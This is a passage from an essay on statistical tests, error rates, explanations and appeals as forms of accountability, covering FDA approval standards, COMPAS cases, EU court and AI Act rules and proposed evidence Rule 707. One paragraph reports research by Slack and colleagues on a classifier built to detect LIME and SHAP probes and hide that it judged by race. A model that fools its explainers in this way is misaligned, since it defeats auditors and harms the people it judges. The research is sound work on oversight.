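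- a rule fixed in advance, so that nobody can adjust the standard to suit the result
- a known error rate, so that outsiders can judge how often the rule goes wrong
- reasons in the individual case, so that a person learns what counted against her
- a way to contest the decision before someone who has the power to correct it

Known odds or error rates, stated reasons and a right of appeal can each exist without the others. A lottery for school places follows a fixed rule with known odds but gives families no reason for the result. A judge can give careful written reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision, but hardly any judges know how often their own decisions are wrong.

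### Tests as rules made before the data

Recht (2025) argues in *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* that the main function of statistical tests is to fix rules in advance. His chief example is drug approval. A 1962 American law requires "substantial evidence" that a new drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the companies applying for approval took this to mean two randomised trials, each significant at the 0.05 level, although nobody had written down a numerical standard.

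Recht calls such a standard ex ante policy, a rule that people design before the data exist to govern what they do afterwards. For one trial he writes it as

approve the drug if R(X, Y) ≥ t/√n

Here X is whether a patient got the drug, Y is whether the patient recovered, R is the correlation between them and n is the number of patients. Setting t to 1.96 gives the usual 5% test. In the earlier trial, 120 of the 200 treated patients recovered, as did 100 of the 200 others. The correlation is 0.1005 and the threshold is 1.96/√400, or 0.098, so the drug passes. If one fewer treated patient had recovered, the correlation would have been 0.095 and the drug would have failed. Recht accepts that the exact threshold is a convention and says t might as well be 2.

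Recht contrasts rules made in advance with ex post inference, in which people draw conclusions about the world after seeing the data. He argues that mathematicians can prove theorems about the rules, while conclusions drawn afterwards are complex and subjective. Rules made in advance are valuable because they restrain people with a stake in the result, such as drug companies that want sales and academics who want publications. If the bar is agreed beforehand, they can't choose whichever standard their results meet. Anyone who thinks the bar is too low can lobby for a higher one. Recht would rather call hypothesis testing in psychology a regulation than a ritual, as Gigerenzer called it.

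Mayo had answered an earlier version of this argument in *Response to Ben Recht's post* on her blog, Error Statistics. Recht had asked whether regulators could reasonably use tests even if the tests have little value as a source of knowledge, and she asked who had shown that they have so little. In her view, critics either point to misuses, such as treating a significant result as proof of a researcher's whole theory, or assume a different idea of evidence. She adds that people who cite failed replications against significance tests rely on significance tests to identify the failures. She thinks a good long-run error rate is necessary but not sufficient, because a test should also show which claims about this particular drug the data have probed well. Her severity figures are meant to show this.

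A regulator could approve any drug for which a twenty-sided die lands on 1, a rule with a type I error rate of 5%. Everyone would know the rule in advance and no company could manipulate it, but nobody would accept it, because it ignores the data and so has very little power. Recht can reply that statisticians also calculate a rule's power beforehand, and he does count power analysis as ex ante policy. But a regulator who cares about power cares whether approval depends on what the drug does. A statistical test is a good regulation only because it also probes a claim, as Mayo holds. The remaining dispute is whether a single trial's result is evidence about that drug, and an official can apply the test without settling this.

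### How the drug regulator balances the two errors

If a test is a policy, someone has to decide how many useless drugs to approve for the sake of the useful ones. In the United States the FDA makes that decision, and it changed the balance in 2026. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as evidence of how the drug works in the body, would usually be enough for approval. Makary was then the agency's commissioner and Prasad one of its directors.

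They state the statistical cost plainly. If a company tests an inert substance, one trial will favour it by chance 250 times in 10,000, but two trials in a row only 6 times, because 0.025 × 0.025 is about 0.0006. (The figure is 2.5% because it counts only errors in the drug's favour.) How many approvals would be mistakes also depends on how many of the tested drugs work. If every trial has a power of 90%, and we ignore the confirmatory evidence, the shares are:

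| Drugs tested that really work | Approvals that are mistakes, one trial | Approvals that are mistakes, two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |

Prasad and Makary argue that companies now understand biology well enough to avoid testing inert substances, which would put modern medicine closer to the 50% row. If so, a second trial prevents few mistakes. It also costs $30 million to $150 million and raises the share of effective drugs that fail from 10% to 19%. For a poorly understood disease, the 10% row may be more accurate, and a second trial then matters a great deal. Prasad and Makary also point out that a badly designed trial can mislead no matter how many times a company runs it.

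FDA's draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, published in June 2026, allows the significance level to vary with the drug and the disease. The agency may expect a stricter level than usual where earlier evidence for a drug is weak. It may accept a looser one where a disease is deadly and has no treatment, and it cites patients who would accept less certainty in return for earlier access. The company has to justify the level beforehand and agree on it with the agency. The draft is not binding and was open for public comment until 22 September 2026.

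The standard would still be set before the data come in, as Recht wants, but companies and officials would settle much of it separately for each drug, whereas everyone in the industry knew the old convention. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that people ask the agency for examples of when it would accept a looser level or expect a stricter one. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials were concerned about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

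### What a test and a score provide

| Demand | Significance test | Model judged only on its test score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fixed in advance | Yes, if researchers choose the analysis before seeing the data | In part: the same inputs give the same output until the developer changes the model, but nobody has to announce the cut-off |
| Known error rate | Yes: a type I error rate, and power against a stated alternative | Yes: an average error on cases like those in the test set |
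| Reasons in the individual case | No | No |
| A way to contest and correct | Other researchers can check the analysis or repeat the trial | None, unless the user of the model provides one |

Regulators can use a significance test to justify a drug's approval to the public, but the test cannot show why the drug did not help a particular patient. This is seldom a problem, because the approval was a decision about the drug, and the patient's doctor can still change her treatment. When a bank uses a predictive model to refuse someone a loan, the decision is about that person. The model's average error rate across the test set does not show whether it was right about her, and the process may not require anyone to review her application.

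### Whether measured accuracy is enough

One could argue that a developer who publishes a reliable error rate has done everything accountability requires. This argument depends on the assumptions that the people affected want decisions to be as accurate as possible, that a test on independent cases measures this accuracy, and that giving reasons or hearing appeals would not improve it.

Using models that nobody can explain has respectable support in medicine. London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) points out that doctors have long prescribed drugs whose workings nobody understood, because there was good evidence that they helped. That is a sound defence of the CONCERN warning system, which lowered deaths in a randomised trial. But the comparison does not justify using a model that has only a test score, because a score measures only how well the model forecasts,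 while a drug trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use the drug.

A test on independent cases measures how often a model's predictions are correct, within the limits already described. But a model can accurately predict the wrong outcome, as the score that predicted medical costs did.

People may want more than the highest average accuracy. Two models with the same error rate can disagree about individuals, as the two blood-marker models did. Suppose a bank picks one of two equally accurate models and rejects an applicant whom the other model would have approved. The bank can cite the error rate to justify using either model, but that doesn't give her a reason why she should be the one who goes without the loan.

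Appeals can improve accuracy by correcting mistakes in individual cases. In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had an excellent prison record, after the risk tool COMPAS gave him a high score. He discovered that an official had answered one of the tool's questions about him wrongly, but he could not show how much this had affected his score because the company that makes COMPAS keeps the tool's weights secret. Any test of the tool on ordinary prison records would include such mistakes in its error rate. Even if that rate were exactly right, Rodríguez's score would still be wrong because of an answer that an official could have quickly corrected.

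Accuracy seems to be enough for a machine that reads addresses for the post office, because mistakes do little harm, people notice them quickly and the letter can be sent again.

### Whether people must be able to read the model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) takes nearly the opposite view of decisions such as bail and medical treatment, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She suggests that for some of these decisions the law might forbid an opaque model whenever a readable one performs equally well. A stronger version of her position is that only a readable model is accountable. That is true only if people can't contest what they can't inspect, explanations of opaque models are unreliable, readable models give people what they need, and some readable models are accurate enough.

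Explanations produced after the fact are often unreliable. They typically come from a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Rudin argues that the imitation can never match the original perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image on which a network supposedly relied. When they erased what the network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, some of the methods still produced almost the same highlights.

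A dishonest developer can exploit the weakness. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) studied two popular methods that explain a decision by feeding the model many altered versions of the case. The altered versions look slightly unnatural, so a model can learn to recognise them. They built a classifier that judged real defendants purely by race but switched to a harmless variable when it detected an altered case. The explanations often pointed to the harmless variable.

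But some facts about an opaque model can be learned without imitating it. Anyone who can run the model can change one entry in a person's file and see exactly how the output changes. Rodríguez could have contested his score this way, without reading the formula, if the company had run it again with the corrected answer. So a person needs access to the model's behaviour, and a readable model is one way to get it.

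Readable models do not always give people the explanation they need. Rudin describes a list of rules that predicts arrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A 19-year-old man with a clean record can see that the prediction is based on his age and sex, and he can argue that this is unfair. But the rule is only an association found in arrest records, so it fully explains the prediction without explaining why he in particular would commit a crime.

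Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, perhaps because they had more information to take in.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is better supported. She holds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the data are tables of meaningful variables. Two results support this: Caruana's readable model slightly outperformed a random forest on pneumonia records, and a model with two variables roughly equals COMPAS. Simple models can be much less accurate on other kinds of data. Breiman's random forest made far fewer errors than a single tree on images of letters, but hardly fewer on diabetes records. Most decisions about bail,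 credit and benefits use tables, so developers can seldom justify an opaque model for these decisions on grounds of accuracy.

### A prison sentence in Wisconsin

Police connected Eric Loomis with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the trial judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of the scores because the formula was a trade secret. He also objected that the tool took his sex into account.

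In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers and the public records that went into the score, and that including sex made the tool more accurate. But it ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups of offenders, that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place.

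The court thus put the duty to give reasons on the judge rather than the tool, and let defendants contest the inputs but not the weights. These protections are weaker than they look. Rodríguez could also check his inputs, and it helped him little. A judge who reads that nobody has validated a score can't tell how far to discount it, because the judge gets that warning instead of an error rate, which the state could have measured from its own records.

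The ruling also left open who should weigh jailing people who would not have reoffended against releasing people who would. In practice, the company sets the cutoff between medium and high risk, and each judge decides privately how to interpret the rating.

### A phone contract in Austria

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The EU's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and on 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means in case C-203/22.

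The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. Loomis, by contrast, lost his challenge without any judge having examined the trade secret.

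The court's suggestion can be applied to any kind of model. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and an applicant has 58. The agency tells her that she would have scored 61 if her recorded income had been €1,800 instead of €1,600. She can check the recorded figure and have it corrected if it is wrong. If it is right, she has learned how the model treats income, but not whether a higher income would make her more likely to pay her bills.

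The ruling gives her reasons and the means to contest them, but no error rate. The company that uses the score still decides how many reliable customers to turn away for each bad debt it avoids, and it does not have to tell anyone that number.

### Accuracy and explanation in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for both accuracy and explanation. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include many used for credit, hiring and policing, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The maker must state that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use supplied to customers. Article 86 applies when a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and, in that person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person then has a right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from whoever used the system,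 of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The right to explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, and its original starting date was 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so lawyers can argue that it has little to apply to until the postponed duties take effect.

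The Act sets no figure for accuracy and no ratio of missed cases to false alarms. The maker chooses both first, and a regulator who disagrees can rely only on the Act's word "appropriate". A maker could comply by declaring an overall accuracy of 90% for a tool that is 70% accurate for one group, unless the regulator insists on separate figures for each group.

### A model inside a drug trial

The FDA comes closest to asking for evidence that suits the decision. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers models that companies use to support claims about a drug. The company first defines the question the model is meant to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. It then rates the model's risk based on both how much the answer depends on the model and how bad a wrong answer would be.

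In one of the agency's invented examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model alone would decide, and a mistake could kill someone, so the model's risk is high. In the other example, a model checks how full each vial of a drug is, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. A wrong volume would be serious, but the model is only one of two safeguards, so its risk is medium.

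The agency wants stricter performance criteria for riskier models. It asks companies to test on independent data, such as data from another trial, and to report confidence intervals. If a person will work with the model, it also asks companies to measure how the two perform together. It does not require the model to be interpretable, but it does ask for a description of the model's inputs, structure and training.

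Suppose the company in the hospital example wants 95% confidence that the model would send home fewer than 1% of the participants who go on to have the reaction. Even if the model made no such mistake in testing, the test would need at least 299 people who had the reaction, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Few companies would have that many cases of a life-threatening reaction to a drug still in development. When the evidence falls short, the draft lets a company rely less on the model and add other evidence, which here might mean that a doctor also examines each participant before anyone goes home. The Wisconsin court also limited reliance on a model when it told judges not to rest a sentence on the score, but it did not first ask how accurate the score was.

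Here the company proposes how to balance unnecessary nights in hospital against missed reactions, and the agency can object before the trial starts, but participants have no say. The guidance dates from January 2025 and does not bind companies. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's page updated in October, still describes it as a draft.

### Machine output as evidence at trial

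American judges have to decide whether a jury may see a model's output. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires an expert who relies on software to show that the method is reliable. The rule does not clearly apply when no expert testifies, for example when a police officer presents a face-recognition match without knowing how the software works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has proposed a Rule 707 to close this gap.

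Public comments on the proposal divided along the same lines as the two arguments about accuracy and readability. Some people wanted an expert to explain the system in every case. Others thought unbiased validation tests could show a system is reliable, or that future systems might validate themselves. The committee's redraft ordinarily requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It also requires reasonable notice to the other side, so that they have a fair chance to respond.

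The redraft favors the expert because the party offering the evidence must show both that the method is reliable and that the evidence "reflects a reliable application of the principles and methods" to the case in hand. A validation test can support the first claim. But if the test used clear photographs and the suspect's picture came from a dim security camera, the score is poor evidence about this match, and someone has to be able to say so under questioning.

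The new definition of artificial intelligence may cause trouble because it could include an ordinary regression in a spreadsheet. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Most commentators had found the earlier phrase "machine-generated" too broad.

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible start more than three years away. The committee decided that month to study the rule further, and the committee's parent body did not act on it in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant.

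Different people would decide how to balance the two kinds of error at each stage. The maker of a face-recognition system or the police choose how close two faces must be to count as a match. The judge admits the evidence if it is more likely than not to be reliable, a standard that treats wrongly admitting and wrongly excluding it as equally bad. To convict, the jury in a criminal trial must then be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. That standard deliberately favours the accused, as Laplace's court did when it required more votes to convict.

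### Appeals and systematic errors

Trial rules do not cover most automated decisions. In *The Automated State*, the law professor David Freeman Engstrom (2024) describes the case of Robert Williams, who spent thirty hours in a Detroit jail after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. Rule 707 would not have kept him out of jail, because it governs what a jury may see, and the police arrested him before any trial.

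Engstrom argues that critics expect too much of the law. Public law in the United States, Britain and elsewhere has never required governments to be close to fully transparent, and American courts largely refuse to review how an agency chooses whom to investigate. He also warns that extra procedures slow governments down and that wealthy people and companies exploit them more readily than others do. He expects people to pursue accountability mostly through lawsuits under existing law, since legislators are unlikely to pass strict new rules for tools that do good as well as harm.

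He also notes that individual challenges do little to correct systematic errors. Software in Michigan wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud and gave them only a few days to respond. Suppose a system wrongly accuses 10,000 people, one in ten appeals, and every appeal succeeds. The other 9,000 are no better off, and the software is unchanged. A right to contest therefore protects people who know something is wrong and have time to fight it, while a published error rate can also protect those who do not.

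Auditors can estimate how often accusations are false even when the person accused cannot. If officials investigated 500 randomly chosen accusations by hand, they could use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the share of false ones to within about six percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever software made them. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *Legitimacy practices, algorithms, and the new bureaucratic quantification*, studied more than fifty years of reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. They argue that algorithms have changed what makes an agency's authority legitimate in the eyes of the state.
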